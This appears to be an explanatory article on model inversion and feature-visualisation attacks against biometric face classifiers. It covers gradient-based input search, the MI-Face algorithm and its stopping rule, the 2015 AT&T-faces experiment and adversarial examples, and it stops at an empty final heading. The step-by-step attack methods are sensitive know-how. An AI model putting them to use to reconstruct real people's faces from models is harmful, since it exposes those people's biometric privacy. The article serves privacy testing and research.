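# Privacy Risks of Model Inversion and Feature-Visualisation Attacks on Biometric Classifiers

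## Biometric classifiers and what searching over their inputs can expose

A biometric classifier assigns a measurement of someone's body, most often a photograph of the face, to one of a fixed set of people. Developers build one by training a neural network on many labelled photographs, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until it identifies the person correctly in most of them. The trained classifier works without the photographs, so its owner may delete them, ship the model inside a product, or rent out access to it. But the weights still depend on the photographs, and someone with only the model may be able to recover some of what the photographs contained.

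A biometric classifier normally takes a photograph and returns a name, whereas an input search starts with a name and looks for an image that scores highly for it. The search begins with a blank or random image and gradually changes the pixels to raise that score, while the model's weights stay fixed. The resulting image is called a reconstruction, whether it is a good likeness or a meaningless pattern. Researchers call this process feature visualisation, or activation maximisation, when they want to find out what a given part of a network responds to, and model inversion when they want to learn about the people or data behind the model. The computation can be identical in both cases, but they also differ in whether the people in the training set could be harmed. *Model Inversion Attacks* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) defines model inversion broadly, as the recovery of training data or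 of privacy-sensitive characteristics that the model represents, so the term also covers methods other than input search.

### From pixels to a name

To a computer a photograph is a list of numbers. In 2015 Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, worked with small grey portraits of about 10,304 pixels, each pixel a brightness between 0 and 1. A network passes such a list through layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions, and its last layer produces one number per person. This number is the logit, or raw score, and it can take any value, positive or negative. Most classifiers then apply the softmax function, which turns the logits into something that reads like a set of probabilities:

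$$p_c(x) = \frac{\exp z_c(x)}{\sum_j \exp z_j(x)}$$

Here $x$ is the image, $z_c(x)$ is the logit for person $c$, and the sum runs over everyone the classifier covers. The resulting values, called confidences, lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The label is the person with the highest confidence. If a classifier covers three people and an image gives logits of 5, 2 and 1, the confidences are 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%, and the label is the first person's name.

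Subtracting 10 from all three logits would leave those percentages unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between the logits. A confidence of 93.6% therefore means that the image scores much higher for one person than for the other two, but the image need not look like that person. The classifier also cannot answer "nobody", so even a stranger's face receives confidences that add up to 1. In *Confidently Wrong* (Zhang, Lan and colleagues, 2026), an ordinary classifier trained on FaceScrub, a collection of photographs of 530 people, gave faces from outside its training set an average top confidence of 0.42, compared with about 0.002 for an even spread over all 530 people.

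### The gradient with respect to the image

The gradient of a chosen score with respect to the input shows which way a search should change each pixel to raise that score. It contains one number per pixel, which is the rate at which the score rises as that pixel gets brighter. If the number is 0.8, brightening the pixel by 0.01 raises the score by roughly 0.008. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) introduces the same quantity as the basis of saliency maps, pictures that mark the pixels where a small change would most alter the prediction.

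Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, explain it from the simplest case, a linear classifier, where $z_c(x) = w_c^\top x + b_c$. Each pixel has a fixed weight for each person, and the gradient of the logit is just that list of weights, whatever the image. Since there is one weight per pixel, anyone who holds the model can lay the list out as a picture. In a deep network the gradient differs from image to image, but close to any particular image $x_0$ the network still behaves almost linearly:

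$$z_c(x) \approx z_c(x_0) + g^\top (x - x_0), \qquad g = \left.\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}$$

The approximation fails for large changes, so a search takes many small steps and recomputes $g$ after each. Backpropagation computes all the entries of $g$ in a single backward pass through the network. Training also uses backpropagation, but to adjust the weights, whereas an input search keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image.

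It matters which score the search climbs. Differentiating the logarithm of the confidence gives

$$\nabla_x \log p_c = \nabla_x z_c - \sum_j p_j \, \nabla_x z_j$$

The first term raises the target's own logit. The second lowers the logits of every identity that currently has some of the confidence. A search on confidence can therefore make progress by making the image less like everyone else, without making it more like the target. For this reason, Simonyan and colleagues maximised the raw logit, and they found the images from the softmax version less clear. They worked with a thousand everyday image categories, not with faces.

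### Classifiers, verification systems and attribute classifiers

Everything so far concerns closed-set classifiers, which have one output per person. Such a classifier can identify only people in its training data, and adding someone new requires retraining at least the last layer. The obvious target for an input search is the output labelled with the person's name.

A verification system has no such output. The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) divides a face recognition algorithm into three parts: a detector that finds and crops the face, a feature extractor that computes a list of numbers from it, and a comparator that returns a similarity score for two such lists. The list is called an embedding, and the version stored for an enrolled person is a template. If the score passes the operator's threshold, the system treats the two faces as the same person. The Congressional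 Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) distinguishes one-to-one verification, as when a phone unlocks, from one-to-many identification, which compares a face with a whole database. Both compare templates, so enrolling someone means storing one more list of numbers, and a stranger can fail to match anyone.

An attribute classifier sorts faces by sex, age band or some other trait without identifying anybody. A search on its "female" output may show what the network associates with the thousands of people who carried that label in training, but no output corresponds to any one of them. This protects individuals less if only a handful of people carried the label. The US standards institute NIST has evaluated such tools separately from recognition systems since 2023. However, the Congressional Research Service notes that vendors sometimes market attribute tools as facial recognition,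 and bills before Congress define the boundary between the two differently, so a tester should establish what the outputs are before planning a search.

Most inversion papers study closed-set classifiers. Fang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 130 papers in *Privacy Leakage on DNNs* and found that classification is the usual target. Most deployed products instead work with embeddings, as does state-of-the-art facial recognition in general, according to Le and Carlsson. But closed-set models have also been offered commercially. Fredrikson and colleagues listed several services that let customers upload photographs labelled with names and train a recogniser on them.

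The mismatch affects whose faces are at risk. According to the National Academies, developers usually train the feature extractor in their own laboratories and rarely on data from the place where the system will run. If an airport buys such a system, any traces of faces in the weights come from the developer's training subjects. The travellers are exposed mainly through their stored templates, which someone can turn back, with some difficulty, into an image that somewhat resembles the original face. *LBFTI* (2026), for example, assumes an attacker who has obtained a template, perhaps from a leaked database, and who can submit any number of other faces to the same system and collect their templates. The attacker uses those pairs to train a second network that maps templates back to faces. *GMoE-FTI* (2026) aims to train one such network that works across several categories of extractor. A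 high success rate in these papers is evidence about stolen templates but little evidence about what a classifier's weights reveal, and vice versa.

### Levels of access and what counts as a leak

How much a search can do depends on the tester's access to the system. Anyone who can download the model file has white-box access, which means they have the weights, can compute exact gradients, and can run the model as often as needed on a private machine. With score-only access, the tester sends in images and receives confidences or similarity scores. They can estimate a gradient by changing pixels slightly and observing the scores, but the number of queries needed grows with the number of pixels. Decision-only access returns just the label, or an accept or reject, so most small changes to an image don't visibly change the output.

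Many papers use "black-box" for any access short of white-box, although what the attacker receives varies widely. The attackers in *LBFTI* and *GMoE-FTI* have black-box access but receive a complete template for every face they submit, which is far more information than a name. Zhou and colleagues divide restricted access by whether the interface returns all the confidences, only the label, or an internal representation such as an embedding. A test report that describes access only as "black-box" omits the most important fact, which is what the interface returns.

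A threat model should cover what the attacker already has as well as their access, because the tester needs to establish what someone with that access can learn about a person that they did not know before. Fredrikson and colleagues imagined an attacker who knows a name but has neither the training photographs nor a way to obtain similar ones. If that attacker recovers a recognisable face, they have learned something new from the model. An attacker who already has a good portrait of the person gains little from a blurry reconstruction. Some of what appears in a reconstruction was also never private. Everyone knows that faces have two eyes above a nose, and a search that uses a collection of public faces will produce plausible skin and hair for anyone.

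Yang, Chang and Liang (2019), in *Adversarial Neural Network Inversion via Auxiliary Knowledge Alignment*, distinguish two kinds of inversion attack. In data reconstruction, the attacker has the model's output for a particular unseen photograph and wants to recover it. In training class inference, the attacker wants a recognisable image of a person the model was trained on. A search that starts from a name is training class inference, and it can produce a good likeness that doesn't match any single training image.

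Membership inference is a different test from inversion. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016) defines it as deciding, from a given record and black-box access to a model, whether the record was in the training set. *Reversing the Irreversible* (Gomez-Barrero and Galbally, 2024) distinguishes the two by what the attacker starts with: membership inference requires the biometric sample, whereas inversion produces a sample the attacker lacked. If a closed-set classifier labels its outputs with names, the labels already reveal who was in the training data, and membership inference can only add whether a particular photograph was. The two definitions don't imply that a model vulnerable to one attack is vulnerable to the other. An attacker might be able to tell that a model was trained on a certain passport photo, yet fail to recover a recognisable face by searching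 over the model's inputs, so passing one test doesn't remove the need to run the other.

### Where the methods came from

Inversion attacks on biometric classifiers grew out of two lines of research. Biometric engineers long assumed that nobody could turn a template back into a face or a fingerprint. Gomez-Barrero and Galbally date the first challenge to 2001, when Hill reconstructed fingerprints from stored templates. Others later reconstructed faces from match scores by altering a synthetic face and keeping the changes that raised the score. Meanwhile, neural network researchers were searching over inputs to inspect their own models. Linden and Kindermann (1989), in *Inversion of multilayer nets*, computed step by step an input that would give a chosen output, and noted that the result was not unique and depended on the starting point. Erhan and colleagues used gradient ascent on images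 in 2009 to visualise units in deep networks, and Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to large image classifiers. The two lines met in 2015, when Fredrikson and colleagues searched over the inputs of a face classifier for the face that matched a given name. Their networks were small, and Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019) still reported that inversion had succeeded only on simple models. To invert deep networks, they searched over the latent code of a generator, a network that turns this short list of numbers into a realistic image. Most current attacks on face classifiers derive from this method.

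### The recurring datasets

Four face datasets come up repeatedly. Fredrikson and colleagues attacked models trained on the AT&T set, which holds 400 black-and-white images, ten each of 40 people. They trained on seven images per person and kept three for checking, and their three models had error rates between 3.3% and 7.5%. The set is tiny by present standards, so results on it are weak evidence about modern networks.

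Current work mostly uses FaceScrub and CelebA, which *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026) describes as the two main datasets for high-resolution inversion. Both stand in for the private photographs that an attacker is not supposed to have. FaceScrub supplies the 530 people already mentioned. CelebA has 202,599 images of 10,177 people, but tests normally use a fraction of it. Smith and colleagues train on 30,038 images of 1,000 people. In their experiments, an undefended classifier named the right person for 94.3% of FaceScrub test images and 84.5% of CelebA ones.

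FFHQ serves as the public dataset. It contains 70,000 high-resolution portraits from the photo-sharing site Flickr and is often used to train generators. The portraits are not labelled with names, so they cannot be used to train a classifier to identify people. The people in FaceScrub and CelebA are celebrities who may also appear in FFHQ, but without names, a tester who searches with an FFHQ generator cannot look up whether the targeted person's face was among its training images.

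## Running the search from a class label to an image

An input search needs a trained classifier, the label of a person it covers, and a way to compute gradients. With white-box access the procedure takes only a few lines of code. It chooses a starting image $x_0$ and then repeats one update:

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}\big(\mathrm{process}\big(x_t + \lambda \, \nabla_x s(x_t)\big)\big)$$

Here $s$ is the score to raise and $\lambda$ is the step size. "Process" is an optional clean-up of the image, and "clip" restricts each pixel value to the range a photograph can have. The loop runs until a stopping rule is met.

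### The parts of the loop

Most implementations start from random noise or an image of zeros, which is black if the model takes pixels between 0 and 1. Many models take inputs rescaled to run from −1 to 1. For these models, zero is mid-grey, and the search has to clip pixel values to that range.

Parts of the starting image can remain in the result, because the search changes only what the score depends on. In a one-layer classifier covering 40 people and 10,304 pixels, the gradient is always a weighted sum of 40 weight vectors, so before clipping the search can change the image in at most 40 independent directions. Random noise in the other 10,000 or so directions would remain, which is a good reason to start the search from a blank image. In deep networks, by contrast, searches from different random images often converge to similar results, even when the output responds to several distinct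 kinds of image (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*). If the training photographs show someone both with and without glasses, a tester who reruns the search from new starting images may get the same version every time.

Testers choose the step size by trial and error. A value from one paper rarely works for another model, because the size of the gradient depends on the network and the score.

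Clipping matters because a classifier will accept pixel values that no camera could produce. Without it, a search on a one-layer model can push the confidence ever closer to 100% by making some pixels ever brighter and others ever more negative, but the result isn't a photograph. The basic search doesn't blur or denoise the image, though a tester can add either at the processing step. It also changes the pixels directly, whereas more elaborate searches adjust a generator's latent code.

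### Two people and four pixels

We can do the whole search by hand for a classifier with two people, A and B, and four-pixel images. Suppose each person's score is a weighted sum of the pixels with no bias term, and the weights are $w_A = (2, -1, 1, 0)$ and $w_B = (-1, 2, 1, 0)$. A bright first pixel raises A's score and lowers B's, and a bright second pixel does the opposite. A bright third pixel raises both scores equally, and the fourth pixel affects neither.

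Start with every pixel at 0.5. Both logits are then 1, so the confidence in A is 0.50. With two people, the gradient of A's log-confidence simplifies to

$$\nabla_x \log p_A = p_B \,(w_A - w_B) = p_B \,(3, -3, 0, 0)$$

At the start $p_B$ is 0.5, so the gradient is $(1.5, -1.5, 0, 0)$. A step of 0.2 adds 0.3 to the first pixel and subtracts 0.3 from the second. The new image is $(0.8, 0.2, 0.5, 0.5)$, with logits of 1.9 for A and 0.1 for B, and the confidence in A rises to 0.86. The next step is smaller because $p_B$ has dropped to 0.14, and it raises the confidence to 0.91. At the fifth step both changing pixels reach the ends of their range, which gives the image $(1, 0, 0.5, 0.5)$ and a confidence of 0.95, the highest this classifier can assign to any valid image.

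The third pixel's value never changed because its weight is 1 for both people and cancels out of $w_A - w_B$. If that pixel recorded a feature that A and B share, such as dark hair, the reconstruction would not show it, even though the model uses it. Searching on confidence therefore recovers only the part of A's appearance that distinguishes A from B.

Raising A's logit produces a different image. The gradient is now $w_A$ itself, so one step of 0.2 changes the image to $(0.9, 0.3, 0.7, 0.5)$, with the third pixel brighter than before.

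| Search | Pixels | Logit of A | Logit of B | Confidence in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Log-confidence, one step | (0.8, 0.2, 0.5, 0.5) | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.86 |
| Log-confidence, limit | (1, 0, 0.5, 0.5) | 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.95 |
| Logit, one step | (0.9, 0.3, 0.7, 0.5) | 2.2 | 0.4 | 0.86 |
| Logit, limit | (1, 0, 1, 0.5) | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.95 |

After one step and at the limit, the two searches reach the same confidence with different images, so a tester cannot tell them apart by confidence alone. The fourth pixel stays at 0.5 in both searches, so its value in the reconstruction comes entirely from the starting image.

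### Logit, confidence or margin

In a real network, raising one logit can raise another even further, so the finished image may not receive the intended label. The example is too small to show this, but Nguyen and colleagues describe a search for the hartebeest, an antelope, that also strongly activates the output for the similar-looking impala. Two people who resemble each other could cause the same problem in a face classifier. Searching on confidence rules this out, but the image loses whatever the two classes have in common.

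Nguyen and colleagues suspect a numerical cause for the less clear softmax images that led Simonyan and colleagues to prefer the logit. The gradient of the plain confidence is

$$\nabla_x p_c = p_c \, \nabla_x \log p_c$$

and the extra factor $p_c$ makes the first steps tiny whenever the target starts with little confidence. In a classifier covering 530 people, an image that gives everyone an equal share produces a gradient 530 times smaller than the gradient of the logarithm. Taking the logarithm removes the factor without moving the maximum, and Nguyen and colleagues report that this version works well. *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks* (2020) likewise writes inversion as maximising the log-confidence. Programmers often obtain it by minimising cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which for a single label is just the log-confidence with its sign reversed.

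With log-confidence, the gradient instead shrinks near the end of the search, as the rival's confidence falls. In the four-pixel example, the first step moved each of the two active pixels by 0.30, the second by 0.09 and the third by 0.05. *Pseudo Label-Guided Model Inversion Attack via Conditional Generative Adversarial Network* (2023) identifies this shrinking gradient as a defect of earlier attacks and replaces cross-entropy with a max-margin loss, which raises the target's logit relative to the strongest rival's. The gradient of that loss with respect to the logits doesn't shrink. In the example, its gradient with respect to the pixels would be $(3, -3, 0, 0)$ at every step, and one step with a step size of 0.2 would take both active pixels to their limits after clipping.

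*Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion* (2022) uses the same gap between the target and its strongest rival, on the grounds that the most representative input for a person should also be the most distinguishable from everyone else. The third pixel is a counterexample because it is part of A's appearance in the model, yet neither the gap nor the confidence depends on it. For a face classifier, the practical solution is to run the search on both the logit and the log-confidence. Features that appear only in the logit version may be traits that the person shares with others in the training set, although some will be meaningless patterns that the network responds to.

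### MI-Face and feature visualisation are the same search

Fredrikson and colleagues called their 2015 algorithm MI-Face. It minimises a cost instead of maximising a score:

$$c(x) = 1 - p_c(x) + \mathrm{AuxTerm}(x)$$

AuxTerm is a place for anything the attacker already knows. In one version of the attack, the attacker holds a blurred photograph of someone and uses it to guide the search towards a sharp one. When the attacker has only a name, AuxTerm is zero. The gradient of the cost is then the gradient of the confidence with a minus sign, so each step down the cost is a step up the confidence:

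$$x_i = \mathrm{Process}\big(x_{i-1} + \lambda \, \nabla_x p_c(x_{i-1})\big)$$

Activation maximisation also takes gradient steps, which increase the activation of a chosen unit. If that unit is the softmax output for person $c$, each step is identical to a step of MI-Face. Feature visualisation commonly subtracts a penalty for unnatural images, which corresponds to the optional AuxTerm that MI-Face adds to its cost. It may also blur the image at every step, which corresponds to MI-Face's optional call to Process.

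Feature visualisation and model inversion differ in what the user may conclude from the result. Nguyen and colleagues searched for an image that would make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch" and obtained branches and trees with no birds. In later tests on real photographs, the network still reported a bird after someone had edited it out. That result is useful for debugging because it exposes a false association. If a search for a named person likewise returned the wall behind them in their training photographs, it would reveal something about the data, but nobody could recognise the person from it.

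The cost function also has no term for an individual photograph. Zhou and colleagues therefore classify the output of the 2015 attack as a representative image of the class. The documentation for the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source security library with a version of MI-Face, describes the algorithm's output as "the inferred training samples", which could suggest that the attack recovers individual photographs.

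### A stopping rule that cannot mean what it says

Fredrikson and colleagues capped the MI-Face search at 5,000 steps of size 0.1. They ended it earlier if the latest cost was at least as high as every cost in the previous 100 steps, or if the cost passed a threshold $\gamma$, which they set to 0.99. In the printed algorithm, the cost passes the threshold when it is at most $\gamma$.

Taken literally, the rule to stop when the cost is at most 0.99 would end most searches almost immediately. With AuxTerm at zero, a cost of 0.99 means a confidence of 1%. The classifiers covered 40 people, so an image that resembles none of them in particular would get a confidence of about 2.5% for each person, or a cost of 0.975. That is already below the threshold, so the search would stop after one step and return a nearly blank image. The accompanying text reverses the comparison and has the search stop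 when the cost is at least 0.99. The search would then stop when confidence in the target is almost zero, but not when it succeeds.

The intended threshold was probably 99% confidence, which is a cost of 0.01, because this fits the reported run lengths much better than the literal rule does. On the simplest model the search took 5.6 steps on average, while the literal rule would give about one. The 100-step window is unlikely to have ended these runs, because in the first 100 steps it can end a run only if the cost rises back to its starting value.

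Later implementations handle the stopping rule differently. *Introducing Model Inversion Attacks on Automatic Speaker Recognition* (2023) restates the algorithm for voices and calls $\gamma$ the "minimum cost threshold". This wording keeps the direction of the printed test and makes sense only if $\gamma$ is small. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *Model Inversion MIFace* page keeps the default of 0.99, the step size and the window, but doubles the cap to 10,000 steps. It describes the value only as a threshold for the stopping criterion and doesn't give the direction of the comparison, so a tester should check the code before trusting a short run. AIJack, another open-source library of attacks and defences, has no cost threshold among its settings and takes a fixed number of steps, 100 by default.

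For a new test, it is clearest to state the stopping rule as a confidence threshold and to record which condition ended each run. A threshold of 0.99 may be unreachable. In the four-pixel example, the confidence can't exceed 0.95, so the search would stay at that limit from step 5 until the 100-step window ended it at step 105.

Setting the stopping threshold too high can also make the reconstruction match other models less well. *DiffMI* (2025) attacks recognition systems that compare embeddings, so it raises a similarity score instead of a class confidence, but it also needs a stopping threshold. In its experiments, the reconstruction matched reliably on other recognition models only when the score was well past the target system's own acceptance threshold. Beyond a second, higher threshold, further steps added little similarity and made the match on other models worse, because they fitted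 the image to quirks of the model under attack. *DiffMI* therefore stops at the second threshold. If classifiers behave the same way, a good stopping rule matters more with a max-margin loss, because its steady gradient keeps the search from slowing down by itself.

### The 2015 experiment on 40 faces

Fredrikson and colleagues trained three classifiers on the AT&T faces and ran the search for all 40 people on each. The first was softmax regression, a single layer of weights followed by softmax. The second was a multilayer perceptron with one hidden layer of 3,000 units. The third took its two hidden layers, of 1,000 and 300 units, from a stacked denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and rebuild it.

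Every search began from an image of zeros and used exact gradients. Process did nothing for the first two models, and the printed algorithm has no separate clipping step, so nothing in it keeps their images' pixels between 0 and 1. For the autoencoder, the attackers searched over the 1,000 numbers in the first hidden layer. At every step they decoded those numbers into an image, removed noise, sharpened the result and encoded it again. They published a reconstruction of one person with and without this processing, and reported that the processing removed much of the noise and brought the brightness closer to that of the training photographs.

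| Model | Error rate | Average steps | Average time | Reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | 7.5% | 5.6 | 1.4 seconds | Sharp, recognisable features |
| Multilayer perceptron | 4.2% | 3,096 | about 21 minutes | Faint outlines of those features |
| Stacked denoising autoencoder | 3.3% | 4,729 | about 11 minutes | Considerably blurrier |

The times are for one reconstruction on an eight-core machine. The autoencoder needed more steps than the perceptron but less time, because each step involved fewer numbers. The error rates come from 120 held-out photographs and correspond to nine, five and four mistakes. These counts are too close to rank the models with any confidence, but they show that the model with the clearest leak was not unusually accurate.

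People can still reproduce the softmax result in a few minutes. Zeping Zhang's *MIA* (2021) provides code for the softmax and perceptron attacks. It replaces the original loss function with cross-entropy "for better results" and omits denoising, which leaves the images slightly noisy. AIJack's *MI-FACE vs DPSGD* runs 100 steps of size 0.03 against a one-layer model that classifies 40 people and was trained with added noise to protect privacy. It displays the result next to a picture labelled "original image", which is the average of the person's ten photographs. An average is the fairer comparison for a search that starts from a class label, but the caption could lead a reader to think the attack recovered a particular photograph.

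### The line-up

Fredrikson and colleagues hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to test whether the reconstructions were recognisable. Each worker saw a reconstruction and five photographs, and either picked the photograph of the same person or answered that the person was not there. One of the five photographs showed the targeted person in 80% of the trials. The researchers say the photographs came from the held-out set, so a correct match would have required recognising the person and not just a picture the model had trained on. They also say, somewhat inconsistently, that they drew the other people's photographs at random from the training set.

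They ran each batch three times with the same images to see whether different workers agreed. As a control, they replaced the reconstruction with an ordinary photograph from the dataset in 10% of the trials. They accepted only workers who had completed at least 1,000 jobs with an approval rating of 95% or more, and limited each worker to three tasks per experiment. A task paid eight cents, with a five-cent bonus for a correct answer, and usually took less than 40 seconds.

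With reconstructions from the softmax regression model, workers answered correctly in 75% of all trials. When the targeted person was in the line-up, they picked the right photograph up to 87% of the time. Guessing among the six answers would succeed about 17% of the time, and workers did at least twice as well with reconstructions from each of the three models. The paper's introduction gives a softmax average above 80%, not the 75% in its results, and may be referring only to trials with the person present.

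The gap between 75% and 87% suggests that workers made more mistakes when the right answer was "not present". Those mistakes would matter to an attacker trying to identify a stranger, who cannot be sure that the right person is among the candidates.

The introduction also reports that skilled workers identified people from the softmax reconstructions with close to 95% accuracy. Fredrikson and colleagues counted workers as skilled if they completed at least five tasks and got at least 75% of them right. Because this selects workers partly for having been right, the 95% overstates how well a comparable group would do on new trials. The 75% accuracy across all workers is the better estimate of what an ordinary viewer can do.

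Even that figure is hard to interpret, because the paper gives no separate score for the control trials with real photographs. Without one, a reader can't tell how many mistakes came from poor reconstructions rather than the ordinary difficulty of matching unfamiliar faces. The line-ups were also fairly easy. The other faces were chosen at random rather than for their resemblance to the target, so a beard or a hairline would sometimes have been enough to identify the right person. Still, the experiment shows that an attacker with only a name and the weights of a small one-layer classifier can often pick the right person from five candidates.

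### Why the deeper models gave worse images

Softmax regression is unusually easy to invert because its weights are practically a picture of the training data. During training, each photograph of person A adds a small multiple of itself to A's weights, $w_A$, and each photograph of someone else subtracts a small multiple of itself. $w_A$ therefore ends up as roughly a weighted sum of A's photographs minus a weighted sum of everyone else's. The search starts from a blank image and adds multiples of the weights for each person, so a face appears within a few steps. The log-confidence of a one-layer model also has no local maxima below the global one, so a search with sensible steps can't get stuck at a poor solution.

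A hidden layer removes both advantages. The pixels influence the score only through thousands of intermediate units, and many different combinations of those units produce the same confidence, including many that do not correspond to a face. The 2015 models also used sigmoid units, which flatten out at both ends and pass back almost no gradient there. That would help explain why the perceptron needed about 3,100 steps while softmax regression needed six. *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks* adds that in deep networks a search over images easily gets stuck in local optima, which may be meaningless patterns of pixels.

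The 2015 experiment can't separate these causes, especially for the autoencoder. That model differed from the others in depth, but the attackers also searched over different variables and filtered the image at every step, and either choice could have blurred the faces. The attack on the autoencoder averaged 4,729 steps against a cap of 5,000, which suggests that many runs stopped before converging.

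*The Secret Revealer*, the 2019 paper by Zhang, Jia and colleagues, calls the earlier results unconvincing even for simple neural networks, a harsher judgement than the line-up might suggest. The networks in use by then were far deeper than any of the three from 2015, and an unconstrained search on them can fail completely. For example, Nguyen and colleagues started from random noise and altered it to raise the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a network that recognises everyday objects. CaffeNet classified the final image as a bell pepper, but a human still could not recognise it as one.

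## Telling a class prototype from an adversarial input

A tester who inverts a face classifier wants a class prototype, an image that shows features typical of the person. Inversion can instead return an image that scores highly for the person's name but doesn't show what they look like, because it is nearly the same computation as an attack designed to produce wrong answers. If confidence were the only test, CaffeNet's unrecognisable image of a bell pepper would count as a success.

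### Two searches that follow the same gradient

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a real input that alters the model's answer but not a human's. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Model Inversion Attacks with Adversarial Examples*, write the attacker's task as finding a change $\delta$ such that

$$\arg\max_i T_i(x+\delta) = y', \qquad y' \neq y, \qquad \|\delta\| \le \eta$$

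Here $T_i$ is the model's output for class $i$, $y$ is the correct label, and $\eta$ is a limit small enough that people can't see the change. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, find such a change in one step by computing the gradient of the training loss with respect to the image, then moving every pixel by the same small amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. An attacker who wants the model to output a particular wrong name lowers the loss for that name, which raises its log-confidence. Model inversion that raises log-confidence follows the same gradient from a different starting image.

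| | Adversarial perturbation | Model inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A real photograph | A blank or random image |
| Size limit | Too small to notice | None, apart from valid pixel values and any added constraints |
| Goal | A wrong answer | A likeness of the target |
| What a human sees if it works | The original photograph, apparently unchanged | A face with the target's features |

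The goals in the table are those of the people running the searches. The score that an inversion maximises has no term for likeness, so the search can change its blank starting image a great deal and still produce an image that nobody recognises.

### Type I and Type II examples

Tang, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack Type I*, sort such failures by comparing the model $f$ with an ideal judge $o$, who always gives the right answer. If both label a real input $x$ correctly, an altered input $x'$ can separate them in two ways:

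$$\text{Type II:}\quad f(x') \neq f(x), \quad o(x') = o(x)$$

$$\text{Type I:}\quad f(x') = f(x), \quad o(x') \neq o(x)$$

In a Type II example, a small change to the input flips the model's output while the judge still sees the same thing. In a Type I example, the model's output stays the same even though the judge now sees a different identity, or no face at all. The names come from statistics, where a Type I error is a false positive and a Type II error is a false negative. Tang and colleagues illustrate both with a digit classifier that had 98.64% test accuracy. It classified a slightly altered handwritten 3 as an 8, and it still output 3 when the 3 was turned into a real 8.

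Type I and Type II adversarial examples have different causes. Suppose correct classification depends on features 1 and 2, but a model reaches 100% accuracy on its training samples using features 1 and 3. Changing feature 3 alters the model's answer even though the correct class stays the same, which produces a Type II example. Changing feature 2 can change the correct class without affecting the model's answer, which produces a Type I example.

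A highly accurate classifier can still miss such features. Tang and colleagues trained a network to tell points on a sphere of radius 0.8 from points on a sphere of radius 1, in 100 dimensions. It made fewer than one error per 10,000 test points, but it had only 90 hidden units and therefore ignored at least ten directions. Moving a point along those directions could take it from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the output.

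A failed inversion that the model still accepts meets the Type I definition. Let $x_y$ be a real photograph of the target $y$, and $x_r$ the reconstruction. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, write the failure as

$$T(x_r) = T(x_y) = y, \qquad o(x_r) \neq o(x_y)$$

This is the Type I formula with different symbols, but the match follows from the definitions. The formula also covers more than meaningless patterns, since a stranger's photograph that the classifier assigns to the target satisfies it. Calling a reconstruction a Type I example therefore identifies a misclassification but doesn't explain how the image got its score.

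Conversely, a classifier can fail to recognise a reconstructed face that people would recognise. Some attacks train a second network to turn a model's outputs back into photographs. Zhou and colleagues cite a test in which classifiers recognised fewer than 2% of the resulting faces, although the faces resembled the originals to human eyes. They attribute this to the second network's training objective, the average squared pixel error, which gives little weight to small errors that can greatly affect a classifier's output. A tester who relied only on the classifier would therefore miss the leak.

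### How 10,304 small changes add up

The effect of small errors is easiest to calculate for a linear model. Take a logit that is a weighted sum of 10,304 pixels, the size of the portraits in the 2015 experiment. Suppose each weight has a magnitude of 0.05, and an attacker changes each pixel by 0.01 in whichever direction helps. Each pixel then adds only 0.0005 to the logit, but together they add

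$$10{,}304 \times 0.05 \times 0.01 \approx 5.2$$

Goodfellow and colleagues give the general rule that the shift in a logit equals the size of the change to each pixel, times the average weight magnitude, times the number of pixels. Each pixel changes by about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, so people would be unlikely to notice. Yet if three people have logits of 5, 2 and 1, adding 5.2 to the second person's logit alone raises the confidence in that person from 4.7% to about 90%.

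Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the logit by only about 0.05. If the attacker instead drew a visible pair of glasses by darkening 200 pixels by 0.5 each, the logit would rise by only 5 even if all 200 changes helped, which is no more than the invisible change achieves.

An unconstrained search on a deep network often ends in noise that the network classifies with high confidence, because each step adjusts all the pixels at once and their small contributions can add up to a high score before any recognisable structure forms. If the search maximises log-confidence, the gradient then shrinks and the search nearly stops. The one-layer face classifier of 2015 avoided this because its weights already resembled portraits. Not every one-layer model has such recognisable weights. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6%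 error. The pattern that raised its error to 99% was the sign of each weight, and people could not readily see how it related to either digit.

The calculation is exact only for a linear model. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested whether deep networks behave linearly between an image and its adversarial version, and found more non-linearity in that direction than in random ones. The calculation shows how small contributions can outweigh a visible feature, but it can't predict how much a real network's score will shift.

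A search doesn't need gradients to find such images. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, made random changes to images and kept those that raised a class's confidence. Within 50 rounds they had static that a digit classifier labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence. On a network with 1,000 everyday categories, static reached 99% confidence for only 45 of them after 20,000 rounds. Regular patterns did better, with a median confidence of 88% after 5,000 rounds. Many of these patterns contained a fragment of the category, such as red stitching on white for a baseball. As in the four-pixel example, the search only had to find features that distinguish the class, whereas a prototype also needs the typical ones.

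### Patterns that predict a class but that people cannot see

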